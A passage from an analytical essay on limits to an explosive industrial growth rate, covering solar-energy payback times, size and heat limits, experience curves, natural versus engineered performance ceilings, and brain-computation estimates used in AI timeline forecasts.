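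Returning to older production methods could also raise the growth rate. On the production data for 1947, the Von Neumann growth rate with free labour was more than twice as high as it is now, because factories used more workers and less machinery for each unit of output. Binder used a computer to find the cheapest recipe for each of 97 comparable products from five years between 1947 and 2017, under restrictions on which goods the different years could exchange. Together with the other changes, this gives a growth rate between 1.69 and 1.84 a year. Binder's overall estimate for known methods is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This estimate is less certain than the 0.79 figure, since nobody has run a factory that combines all these changes, and comparing products across 70 years requires much judgment.

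One reader estimated about five weeks by assuming that everything was made smaller. Many machines work faster when they are small because their parts travel less far. The reader thought machines a fifth of the usual size would be best, and these could later build full-sized ones. But the reader found exceptions, including ovens and electric motors. A miniature economy that depends on processes that don't speed up has the same problem as the two-sector economy with instant workshops.

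### Energy payback

Energy sets a limit that remains even if factories and robots cost nothing. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Let *N* be the number of panels. If all their output goes into making more panels, then

dN/dt = (10 / 100) × N,

so the number of panels grows by at most 0.1 a day and takes at least 6.9 days to double. In general, the growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time, and the shortest doubling time is 69% of it. The reader who had thought that a solar factory with a payback time of a year could not copy itself in less than a year was therefore slightly too strict. It could double in a little over eight months if nothing else slowed it down.

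Binder used energy payback to ask what better technology could achieve. The baseline here differs from the one behind the 0.79 because it leaves out capital that exists only for human workers. Without that capital, today's methods allow growth of 1.15 a year, so the higher figure does not reflect better energy technology.

If the same economy ran on electricity from today's solar panels, its maximum growth rate would be 0.48 a year. Electricity generation would take nearly 1.6 years to reproduce its own output, counting everything that goes into building it. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, so energy explains most of this economy's speed limit.

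The limit calculated from a single sector can also be far too high. In today's fossil-fuelled economy, oil and gas extraction takes only 0.11 years to reproduce itself, which would permit a growth rate of 9 per year. The whole economy can grow at only 1.15 per year, because machinery and buildings have to grow too.

### How little energy materials need

Making a material from what is in the ground and the air takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the process. Chemists can calculate this minimum from measured reaction energies. Iron ore, for instance, consists of iron bound to oxygen, and no process can separate them with less energy than the energy that binds them. The minimum is 6.6 megajoules per kilogram for steel and 29 for aluminium.

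Binder compared the minimum energy needed to make 123 materials with the energy actually used. Most of the minimums lie between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram, and the best bulk-metal plants are already close to them. An aluminium smelter uses about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, or 54 megajoules per kilogram. This is less than twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio.

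The thermodynamic minimum can be a poor guide to the energy production actually takes. Much copper ore, for example, contains sulphur, and turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than it takes to free the metal, so in principle copper production could give off energy. In practice, a mine has to use energy to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for every tonne of copper.

The energy per kilogram can't fall much, so the way to shorten the payback time is to use less material. Present-day solar panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive for 25 years. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, a panel wouldn't need to last nearly that long.

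### A solar grid that lasts one year

Binder designed a solar power system to last one year and use as little material as possible. Its panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, that workers or robots would unroll and staple to the ground. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre, a hundredth of the weight of a glass-covered panel. Two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly, replace the silicon used in an ordinary panel. Each layer is half a micrometre thick.

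The film takes about 4.1 megajoules per square metre to make. Sunlight at a good site averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and Binder assumes that the panel converts 25% of it and then loses a fifth to dust, heat and wiring. That leaves 40 watts, so the payback time for the film alone is

4,100,000 joules / 40 watts ≈ 102,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours.

Making the rest of the system takes more energy than making the film. Cables collect the current, converters raise its voltage, and power lines carry it to factories. For use at night, Binder chose batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the payback time rises to 10.4 days. Cables, converters and the line account for nearly two thirds of that. If making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the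 payback time would still be more than three days.

The factories that make the grid also take energy to build. One aluminium smelting cell in Binder's design takes 2.6 terajoules to build and produces aluminium that embodies 62 terajoules a year, so it must run for about 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it. In a slowly growing economy, the cell would run for years, and the energy used to build it would add little to each kilogram of aluminium. In an economy that grows at a rate *g*, the average age of equipment is 1/*g*. Faster growth therefore means that each cell has produced less aluminium so far, and more of the energy used to build it falls on each kilogram.

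Binder added up this effect for 36 production processes. For the 1,000-kilometre grid with storage, the total payback time in days is

10.4 + 154 × g,

with *g* measured per day. Growth can't exceed one divided by the payback time, which leads to

154 g² + 10.4 g − 1 = 0.

The solution is *g* = 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. The doubling time rises to 16 days when Binder includes the time needed to build factories and process materials. The table gives the results for all four designs.

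| Design | Energy payback without factories | Shortest doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Local use, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Local use, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Storage shortens the time for the long line because the line can then carry a steady current. Without storage, the line would carry a strong current at noon and none at night, so it would need about two and a half times as much metal for the same average power.

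### How far to trust the sixteen days

Several parts of the design are unproven. Laboratories have made perovskite cells of the required type with an efficiency of 28%, but Binder's calculation requires large, thin modules that reach 25% and work outdoors for a year. One catalyst in the battery has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design requires a year of daily use. A reader of Forethought's note had expected wind to stop panels from becoming much lighter. Binder allows 11 grams of steel staples per square metre to hold the film down, but it would take a field trial to find out whether that is enough.

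Binder also relied on the AI system Claude to help design the grid. Claude sized the lightest factory for each production process and estimated how long it would take to build. These estimates are harder to check than government tables of what real factories use, but Binder compared the ten most important with similar industries today. For most of the proposed factories, the energy investment per unit of energy in their output is between a sixth of today's figure and about equal to it, which is optimistic but not wildly so. The trucks are an exception, at one nineteenth, because Binder assumes they run around the clock.

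The doubling time does not depend heavily on these guesses. When Binder replaced the new factory designs with the capital that American industry uses now, the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, before construction delays. Adding up to twelve days of transport and waiting at each step in the supply chain left the doubling times of all four designs between about ten days and a month. These results are not proof, but an error in one component would have to be very large to raise the doubling time from weeks to years.

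However, the calculation covers only energy, and other parts of the economy may be slower to grow. In the baseline with a growth rate of 1.15, making energy free would raise the rate only to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then hold the economy back. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with faster growth. Vehicles, robots and chips are harder to judge because they have long supply chains and nobody can easily work out from physics how quickly a chip factory could reproduce itself. The 16 days therefore limit how fast an economy with this kind of grid could grow, but don't show that the rest of the economy could keep up.

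### Comparison with organisms

Binder notes that the fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions, faster than the one day Shulman gave. But they cannot generate electricity, form large, stable structures or send energy over long distances, so Binder rules out anything like algae as an economy's power source.

Duckweed, which can double in two days, is closer to the solar film, which takes 28 hours to collect as much energy as was used to make it. The film takes more energy to make than the same area of duckweed, but it captures several times as much of the sunlight. The speeds are similar because both are thin sheets that have to collect the energy for their own replacement from sunlight.

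Most of the difference between the film's 28 hours and the grid's 16 days comes from energy storage, power transmission to a city and smelting. Duckweed stores little energy and does neither of the other two.

Binder expects the same energy requirements to limit *nanotechnology*, meaning machines that build things on the scale of molecules. Molecular machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and conductors, and they too would take weeks to double. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of any battery can hold. If the machines instead used power where and when they collected it, the thickness of the solar collector would become the main constraint, and energy alone would not rule out doubling in several days.

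This gives some support to Davidson and Hadshar's figure of days or weeks, at least for the energy supply. Replicators that use sunlight where it falls might double in days, while an economy that moves power between regions would need weeks.

### Limits on size

A speed limit determines how long each doubling takes, and a size limit determines how many doublings are possible. Davidson and Hadshar's figure of about 10^14 robots, some 30 doublings from today's stock, is a size limit. They calculate it by dividing 5% of the sunlight Earth intercepts (8.7 × 10^15 watts) by 100 watts per robot.

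The inputs are rough, but the number of doublings changes little if they are wrong. Binder assumes that a working robot needs a kilowatt, ten times as much as Davidson and Hadshar assume, which removes just over three doublings. Binder also calculates that film panels on all the world's land would deliver 6 × 10^15 watts, somewhat less than their figure, which removes about half a doubling.

Energy has much less room to grow than robots do. The world already uses about 18 terawatts, so covering all land with solar panels would mean only about eight and a half doublings, which would take four and a half months at 16 days each. Some materials would run out earlier. Known reserves of caesium, which the perovskite contains, are too small for 100 terawatts, although Binder thinks other designs could do without caesium. Identified copper resources would be enough for a little over a quarter of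 the land. Such shortages can stop a design after a few doublings, even when each doubling is fast.

Waste heat is another limit on size. Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Fossil and nuclear power add heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, whereas solar power mostly redirects energy that was arriving anyway.

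The size of the effect follows from the law that radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature *T*. For a small increase in the heat that the Earth must get rid of,

ΔT / T ≈ (1/4) × ΔP / P.

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates like a body at 255 kelvin. Adding 1% more heat would raise that temperature by about 0.6 degrees, before feedbacks such as extra water vapour increase the warming. That 1% is 1.2 × 10^15 watts, nearly 70 times what people use today, so energy use would reach it after about six doublings. If nuclear plants powered 10^14 robots at 100 watts each, the added heat would be about 8% of absorbed sunlight, and the same calculation gives about five degrees of warming.

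Solar power avoids this problem only while panels cover a small area. Suppose a panel reflects 5% of sunlight and the ground beneath it reflected 25%. With 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, the panel absorbs an extra 40 watts per square metre, as much as it delivers in electricity. Over a few thousand square kilometres, this extra heat would not noticeably affect the planet's climate, but over all land it would change the climate drastically. Neither this heating nor the nuclear case limits how quickly the first few doublings can happen.

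The number of robots can affect how fast they multiply once space becomes scarce. At Davidson and Hadshar's limit, sunlight provides 100 watts per robot. Making a robot containing 60 kilograms of steel takes at least 400 megajoules, even at the thermodynamic minimum. Collecting that much energy at 100 watts takes 46 days, so the robot population could not double in less than about a month, even if the robots stopped all other work.

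### Why experience curves need a ceiling

An *experience curve* describes how the cost of a product falls as the total amount produced rises. Davidson and Hadshar's three cases, in which robots end up doubling in days, hours or less than a second, come from such curves. If a robot becomes twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so halving the cost doubles the growth rate. Let *n* be the number of times production must double to halve the cost. After *k* doublings, a doubling time that started at one year has fallen to

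T = 1 year × 2^(−k/n).

The studies listed in Forethought's note give very different values of *n*. It is about 3 for the economy as a whole, between 1 and 10 for chemical products, and between 2 and 10 for energy industries. For computer chips it is 0.2, so costs halve five times with each doubling of production. For robots, the investment firm ARK Invest gives 1 but does not publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar settled on a range of 1 to 5.

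Over 30 doublings, the doubling time falls by a factor of 64 with *n* = 5 and by a factor of about 1,000 with *n* = 3. With *n* = 1, it falls below a second after 25 doublings and reaches 0.03 seconds after 30.

Energy alone rules out the last case. For robots to double every second, each would have to supply, on average, about 69% of the energy needed to build a new robot every second. At 400 megajoules per robot, that is about 280 megawatts, the output of about seven square kilometres of Binder's film. The formula doesn't account for the minimum energy needed to make steel or the brightness of the sun, so it predicts faster growth even when these limits make it impossible.

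A separate speed limit corrects this. Suppose that no robot economy can double in less than 16 days. A one-year doubling time is about 23 times as long, so the curve reaches the limit after four or five doublings if *n* = 1, after 13 or 14 if *n* = 3, and after 22 or 23 if *n* = 5. In all three cases, this happens before the robots run out of sunlight.

The ceiling has a relatively small effect on the total time. With *n* = 3 and the speed rising smoothly, 30 doublings take 4.3 years if there is no ceiling, 4.9 years if the ceiling is one doubling every 16 days, and 6.2 years if it is one every six weeks, the doubling time for rats. The first few doublings take up most of the time in all three cases. Without any speeding up, all 30 doublings would take 30 years. How long an industrial explosion would last therefore depends more on the initial doubling time and the rate of improvement than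 on the exact speed ceiling.

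## Whether technology stops where nature does

People in this debate cite fruit flies and rats as evidence that something fast is possible, but they also use nature to argue the opposite. The argument is that if hundreds of millions of years of evolution have got only so far on a problem, engineers will probably get no further. This treats a natural maximum as a ceiling on technology. The inference is sometimes sound, but two eminent scientists were wrong when they applied it to flight.

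### The vulture and the aeroplane

In 1873 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz published a short paper on geometrically similar motions in fluids, mainly to work out how to steer balloons. He also applied the result to birds. As a bird gets larger, the power it needs to stay up grows faster than its muscle, so beyond some size it can't fly. Helmholtz thought the great vultures were probably already at this limit. He also thought people were unlikely ever to lift themselves with wings driven by their own muscles.

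The astronomer Simon Newcomb extended the argument to machines with engines. His *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) compares two flying machines of the same shape, one twice as large in every dimension. The larger one weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, and its engine is more than four but less than eight times as powerful. Newcomb saw the same principle in animals. Fliers range in size from insects upwards, and "the rising series stops with the condor", which is said to struggle into the air after a heavy meal. He concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

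The mathematics supports Newcomb up to a point. An aircraft of weight *W* flying level at speed *v* needs the power

P = W × v / G,

where *G* is its glide ratio, the distance it would travel forward for each metre of height lost with the engine off. The speed it needs to stay up is proportional to √(W/S), where *S* is the wing area. If every dimension doubles, *W/S* doubles too, so the speed rises by a factor of 1.41 and the power by 8 × 1.41, or about 11. Newcomb's engine supplies less than eight times as much. A flying machine that grows without changing shape will therefore sooner or later be too big to fly.

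But a larger machine doesn't have to keep the same shape. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of another article by Newcomb, reports that he stated the law for a machine enlarged "without changing its model". Galileo had noticed the same condition in the seventeenth century. *Physically Similar Systems*, Sterrett's history of reasoning from one system to another, recounts his argument that nature could not make a giant ten times as tall as a man without greatly changing the body's proportions, especially by thickening the bones.

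The Wright brothers gave their aeroplane of December 1903 more wing for its weight than a scaled-up bird would have. It weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and had 47 square metres of wing, so each square metre carried about seven kilograms. A ten-kilogram condor has about one square metre of wing. If it grew to 340 kilograms without changing shape, each square metre would have to carry 32 kilograms.

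Newcomb had considered larger, thinner wings and rejected them as too weak. He said there might be hope if someone found a metal so light that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick weighed no more than a ton, yet was as stiff as a board. Such a sheet has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, so in aluminium, which manufacturers were already selling, it would weigh 1.08 tonnes, close to Newcomb's limit. Stiffness was the harder requirement, but a wing doesn't have to be a solid sheet. The Wrights stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced two wings against each other with struts and wires, and the depth of this structure made it stiff.

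Newcomb also overlooked some evidence. Five years before his article, the American scientist Samuel Langley had flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 11 kilograms, roughly as much as a condor, for about a kilometre.

Newcomb reasonably objected to the argument that, because the nineteenth century had produced many wonders, nothing was impossible. People had tried for thousands of years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only ruler and compasses, before mathematicians proved it impossible. Nobody had a comparable proof about flight, though Newcomb claimed something close to one. In a passage that Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted against him in 1911, he ruled out long-distance flight with any combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force". Showing this would have required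 checking every possible combination, but his scaling argument covers only one shape at different sizes.

### Flying on muscle power

Helmholtz's claim was about muscles, so the Wrights' petrol engine didn't test it. In 1869, four years before his paper, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* had described what a test would need. People have weak chest muscles for their weight, but they could also use their legs. They would also need a very strong, light material. The article said no such material was known, and called flying "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable".

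In August 1977 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the *Gossamer Condor* around a figure-of-eight course in California. The engineer Paul MacCready had designed the aircraft, which was made of aluminium tubes, wire and plastic film. In June 1979 Allen crossed the English Channel in its successor, the *Gossamer Albatross*, which had a carbon-fibre frame. He covered 36 kilometres in 2 hours and 49 minutes.

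The *Albatross* weighed about 97 kilograms with Allen on board and had about 45 square metres of wing. A condor enlarged to that weight would have only about 4.6 square metres. With ten times the wing area, the aircraft could fly at about a third of the speed, which takes about a third of the power at the same glide ratio. Allen had to produce roughly 300 watts. With the condor's proportions, he would have needed about 950 watts, which no athlete could sustain for three hours.

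Helmholtz was therefore wrong about people, although he may have been nearly right about birds. An animal with a wingspan of 30 metres that flies at 13 kilometres an hour would not survive a storm, and it would have trouble finding food or a place to land. But he was also wrong to treat the vulture as the largest animal that muscle could keep in the air. Palaeontologists have since found an extinct bird, *Argentavis*, that weighed perhaps 70 kilograms, and pterosaurs with ten-metre wingspans that probably weighed around 200 kilograms.

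Hovering is even harder than flying forwards, because the wings get no help from oncoming air. In *Aerodynamic Aspects of Animal Flight*, the mathematician James Lighthill puts the heaviest birds that can hover continuously in still air at about 20 grams, the weight of the giant hummingbird. In 2013 a Canadian team hovered a pedal-powered helicopter for 64 seconds. It had four rotors, each about 20 metres across, and weighed over 100 kilograms with its pilot. Muscle therefore lifted more than 5,000 times the natural maximum, but the pilot was exhausted after about a minute.

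### Comparing organisms with machines

Flight is a favourable example for engineers. The table sets organisms against machines in seven kinds of performance.

| Performance | Organism | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight kept in a hover | 20 grams (giant hummingbird) | 56 tonnes (largest helicopter in service) |
| Speed in level flight | About 110 km/h (common swift) | 3,530 km/h (SR-71 aircraft) |
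| Height | 116 metres (coast redwood) | 828 metres (Burj Khalifa) |
| Share of sunlight converted | Up to about 4% over a season (best crops) | 20 to 25% (commercial solar panels) |
| Energy to move one kilogram one kilometre by air | About 2 kilojoules (godwit) | About 1.5 kilojoules (long-haul airliner) |
| Atoms used to store one bit | About 50 (DNA) | About 600,000 (memory card) |
| Dimmest detectable flash | One photon (rod cell in the eye) | One photon (laboratory detector) |

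The two figures for the energy cost of flight are rough calculations. If a flier burns a fraction *f* of its starting weight over a distance *R*, and its fuel contains *e* joules per kilogram, the energy it uses per kilogram and per metre is

e × ln(1 / (1 − f)) / R.

The formula includes a logarithm because the flier gets lighter as it burns fuel. Bar-tailed godwits, which are wading birds, fly 11,700 kilometres nonstop from Alaska to New Zealand. If a godwit burns 45% of its weight as fat, at 39 megajoules per kilogram, it uses 2.0 kilojoules per kilogram per kilometre. An airliner that burns 40% of its weight as kerosene over 15,000 kilometres uses about 1.5.

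These results are nearly equal, but other comparisons favour one side or the other. The research group AI Impacts compared albatrosses and butterflies with nine machines and found that the most energy-efficient fliers were animals. Albatrosses take much of their energy from differences in wind speed above the waves, which doesn't count as fuel. A butterfly flies farther per joule than any airliner, but only because it weighs half a gram. If speed matters, the airliner wins, since it flies about 15 times as fast as the godwit.

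The figures for sunlight also depend on what we count. A panel delivers electricity, whereas a crop stores its energy in a form that keeps for months. If we used the electricity to make fuel and lost half the energy in the conversion, we would still store 10% or more of the sunlight, over twice as much as the best crops. However, we would have to build the panel and the fuel plant, whereas a crop grows its own leaves.

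Engineers still store data far less densely than nature does. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that, at 100 atoms per bit, all the books in the world would fit into a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide. Feynman knew the estimate was safe because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. A current two-terabyte memory card holds 17.6 trillion bits in an element 0.6 millimetres on a side. If that element is a cube, each bit takes up about 6,000 times as much space as Feynman allowed.

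Any typical ratio between nature and engineering therefore depends on which cases are counted. Engineering will look better if the list consists of things people wanted badly enough to build, such as fast vehicles and tall towers, and nature will look better if it consists of things cells have had to do well for billions of years. An average of the rows in this table would mostly reflect how they were chosen.

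### Organisms at a physical limit

Some enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, work about as fast as physics allows. An enzyme can't act on a molecule before the two meet, and in water they meet by diffusion. If they move with a combined diffusion coefficient *D* and react when they come within a distance *R*, the highest possible rate constant is

k = 4π × D × R.

With *D* at 10^-9 square metres per second and *R* at one nanometre, molecules at one mole per litre hit the enzyme about 8 × 10^9 times per second. Only hits on the enzyme's small active site count, so the practical limit is nearer 10^8 or 10^9. Triosephosphate isomerase, which helps cells break down sugar, reaches about 2 × 10^8. A better enzyme of the same kind could hardly be faster in the same solution.

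Most enzymes are far slower than this. In 2011 the biochemist Arren Bar-Even and colleagues collected measurements of several thousand enzymes and found that a typical one reaches about 10^5. Enzymes in central metabolism, which every cell needs all the time, turned over molecules about 30 times as fast on average as those that make more specialised products. Someone who took an ordinary enzyme's speed as the limit would underestimate it by a factor of a thousand or more.

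A rod cell in the eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest amount of light, so no detector can respond to less. But technology has surpassed the eye in the share of photons it detects. Only about a tenth of the photons that reach the front of the eye trigger a rod, while the best laboratory detectors register more than nine in ten.

In these cases we know the limit from a calculation about diffusion or light, and the organisms show that something can get close to it. This is stronger evidence than Helmholtz had when he assumed that physics kept birds from being any bigger than the biggest one he knew.

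### Why evolution stops short

When no such calculation is available, we have to ask why evolution didn't go further. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed a way to do this for drugs and other methods of enhancing people. For each proposal, they posed what they called the *evolutionary optimality challenge*: if the change would be an improvement, why haven't we already evolved that way? They thought a good answer would be one of three kinds.

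An old compromise may no longer be the best one because circumstances have changed. A bird has to grow from an egg, feed itself, escape hawks and repair its own wings, while Allen's aircraft had a ground crew and flew on a calm morning. A jet can burn a tonne of fuel in minutes because an oil industry supplies it. Breeders and engineers can often increase one quality because they have taken over some of the work that limited it.

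Evolution may also have selected for something other than what people want. It favours whatever leaves more descendants, while a farmer wants food. A plant gains by spreading its leaves over its neighbours, even if its top leaves then catch more light at noon than they can use. A field of less competitive plants would let more of that light through to the leaves below and could produce a larger harvest. The best crops' 4% is thus partly the result of competition between plants and shouldn't be treated as the best that leaves could do.

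Finally, evolution may have been unable to reach the better design. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* focuses mostly on this explanation. Natural selection works on small changes to what already exists, and each normally has to be useful on its own. If an improvement needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five. The nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, around a large artery near the heart and back up, about 15 feet in all. It took a direct route in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, and no series of useful small steps has shortened it since.

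Selection is also slow. According to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes on average 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. The first number follows from the approximation

generations = (2 / s) × ln N,

where *s* is the advantage and *N* the size of the population. For a population of a million, the page gives 2,763 generations, but that is the answer for an advantage of 1%. At 3% it would be 921. The correction doesn't harm the argument, because even 768 generations of giraffes take several thousand years.

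According to the page, life uses weak materials because they are easy to evolve. Comparatively weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, so a mutation often produces a slightly different protein that still works. A change to something as tightly bonded as diamond would more often ruin it. This plausibly explains why animals don't grow diamond armour. But the claim that organisms are nowhere near the theoretical limits of strength and energy efficiency is too broad. The best spider silk, which is a protein, is about as strong as good steel at a sixth of the weight. The fastest enzymes are also close to a limit, though it is a limit on speed.

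The optimality challenge explains these exceptions fairly well. Triosephosphate isomerase is ancient, nearly every cell depends on it, small mutations can improve it one at a time, and a faster version is useful to the cell for the same reason it would be useful to a chemist. None of the three explanations for a poor design applies. A jet engine, by contrast, needs metals smelted at temperatures no organism survives, and a partly evolved one would be of no use to a bird.

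A good answer to the challenge removes one reason to believe in a limit, but it doesn't show that anyone can build something better. Feynman's cube has been physically plausible since 1959, and it still doesn't exist. Failing to think of an answer is only moderate evidence that nature has done as well as possible. Helmholtz could have asked why no bird was larger than a vulture, found no reason except muscle power, and become more confident in his mistaken view.

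### The sunlight that life leaves unused

Life as a whole also has a natural maximum. Plants and algae turn about 105 billion tonnes of carbon a year into new growth, which stores energy at a rate of about 130 terawatts. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman puts the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts, or 200,000 terawatts. After more than two billion years of evolution, photosynthesis therefore stores less than 0.1% of that energy.

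If this were the limit, the world's 8 billion people could have about 16 kilowatts each, several times what they use now. Shulman expects that machines could harvest 5% or 10% of the sunlight, enough for over 1,000 kilowatts each. That is at least 60 times as much, so it matters a good deal why life uses so little.

Part of the reason is the low efficiency of leaves, but even at 4% they would store far more energy if they covered the planet and had everything they needed. Clouds and air stop about half of the sunlight before it reaches the surface. Much of the rest falls on open ocean, where algae run short of nitrogen, phosphorus or iron, or on land too dry or cold for dense vegetation. Plants can't bring iron to the South Pacific or water to the Sahara. Shulman's remark about the difficulty of feeding cyanobacteria applies to the whole ocean.

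A solar panel takes raw materials to make, but it doesn't need fertiliser or much water to run, so it works in a desert, where sunlight is plentiful but little grows. The 130 terawatts therefore reflect how much growth the available water and nutrients can support, and are a poor guide to how much light machines could collect. Industry may not be able to produce enough panels, though, because it too would run short of some materials and would have to deal with the heat.

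### When a natural maximum is a ceiling

Before comparing a natural maximum with an engineering goal, one should check that both measure the same thing and that nature has not exceeded the supposed maximum. Helmholtz's vultures fail the second check because *Argentavis* and the largest pterosaurs were larger. A peregrine falcon passes 300 kilometres an hour in a dive, so which bird is fastest depends on whether diving counts.

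Someone who reads the maximum as a ceiling then needs to know what causes it, and whether the same cause would apply to any machine that did the job. Galileo, who gave the warning about giants, also gave a sound example of this kind of inference. Sterrett explains that Galileo worked out the length of a hanging string whose top was out of sight by comparing its swings with those of a short pendulum. While the long string swung 20 times, the short one swung 240 times, so the long one was 12 × 12, or 144, times as long. This works because length and swing time are related in the same way in every pendulum. Newcomb needed a relation between weight and power that held for every flying machine, but his held only for machines of the same shape.

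The best evidence for a ceiling is a calculation from physics that puts the limit close to what organisms achieve, as with the fastest enzymes. The ceiling then applies only to systems that fit the calculation's assumptions. For instance, the minimum doubling time for bacteria is based on the assumption that they copy ribosomes, so a machine without ribosomes would need a separate calculation.

Without such a calculation, the case for a ceiling depends on showing that evolution pushed hard towards the same goal, under constraints that engineers would share, and that small useful steps led all the way there. Nobody has shown this for most of the organisms in this debate. Until somebody does, a natural maximum shows that a speed, size or efficiency is possible, but not that it is the limit. How much further machines could go depends on physics and on the tools available to build them.

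## The brain and evolution as yardsticks for AI

The human brain is the most important natural maximum in forecasts of AI. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. If a brain does its work with a certain amount of computation, a machine that computes as much might be able to do the same work. Forecasters have tried to predict when such a machine could be built by estimating how much the brain computes and when that much computation will become affordable.

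The machine would also have to run the right program. The brain shows that a physical system can produce intelligence, but not how hard it is to find a program that makes a computer do so.

### How much a brain computes

Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) summarises an investigation for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers.

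His main estimate starts from the signals that nerve cells send each other. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. On the estimates Carlsmith finds most plausible, a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals therefore cross synapses every second. One operation per signal is enough for a simple model of what the signal does to the receiving neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated. This gives

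(10^13 to 10^15 signals a second) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

Joseph Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second would be enough to do any task the brain can do, and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

Carlsmith also had to assume that learning fits within this budget and that the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, add little to it. Another method, scaling up from the retina, gives much less precise answers. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, which does the first processing of what we see, does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether you compare mass, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15. But more recent neural networks that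 predict the retina's output use 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, and scaling these up gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

None of these figures is a minimum. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. That many would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

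In 2020 a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10^14 operations a second. Ten of them, for $100,000, would have matched Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. No laboratory had a machine that could do a person's job, although many had more than ten of these chips.

### From a brain to a date

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra tried to include the difficulty of finding the program in a forecast. A neural network acquires its program through training. It works through a huge number of examples, and after each batch the training process adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This takes computation, so the difficulty of finding the program can be measured by the number of operations training requires.

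Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy with Carlsmith, explained the method in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Daniel Filan (2021). She defined *transformative AI* as AI that makes economic growth ten times as fast, which is roughly the usual threshold for explosive growth.

Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Her six answers are called *biological anchors* because each uses a quantity from biology to estimate what an AI system would need. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* goes through each one.

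The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. A person of 32 has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second the total is 10^24. Cotra thought this was far too low. Engineers' first designs are often less efficient than nature's, and if training were that cheap, somebody would probably have done it already. Her median for this anchor was 10^28. (Epoch AI gives a starting figure of 10^27, which probably already includes part of the correction.)

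At the other end, the evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. We can check the result roughly. The best-studied nematode has about 7,000 synapses, so at one operation per synapse per second, 600 million years of evolution comes to

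10^21 animals × 7,000 operations a second × 2 × 10^16 seconds ≈ 10^41 operations.

Most of the weight went to anchors between these extremes, which start from a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra told Filan that a transformative system might need only a tenth of the brain's power, because it wouldn't have to do everything a person does. But she thought engineers' designs were perhaps a hundred times less efficient than evolution's. The network would therefore need about ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 operations for each "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The cost of training it is then

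operations = 10^16 × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points.

Cotra estimated the number of data points from how much data existing networks of different sizes needed. Her largest source of uncertainty was the *horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds per data point. This is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. The horizon is very short for a network that predicts the next word of a text, but it might be years for one that had to learn to run a company.

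The genome anchor also starts from a network with the brain's computing power, but gives it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is under a billion. It assumes very long horizons, because evolution provides feedback on a genome only after an animal has lived with it.

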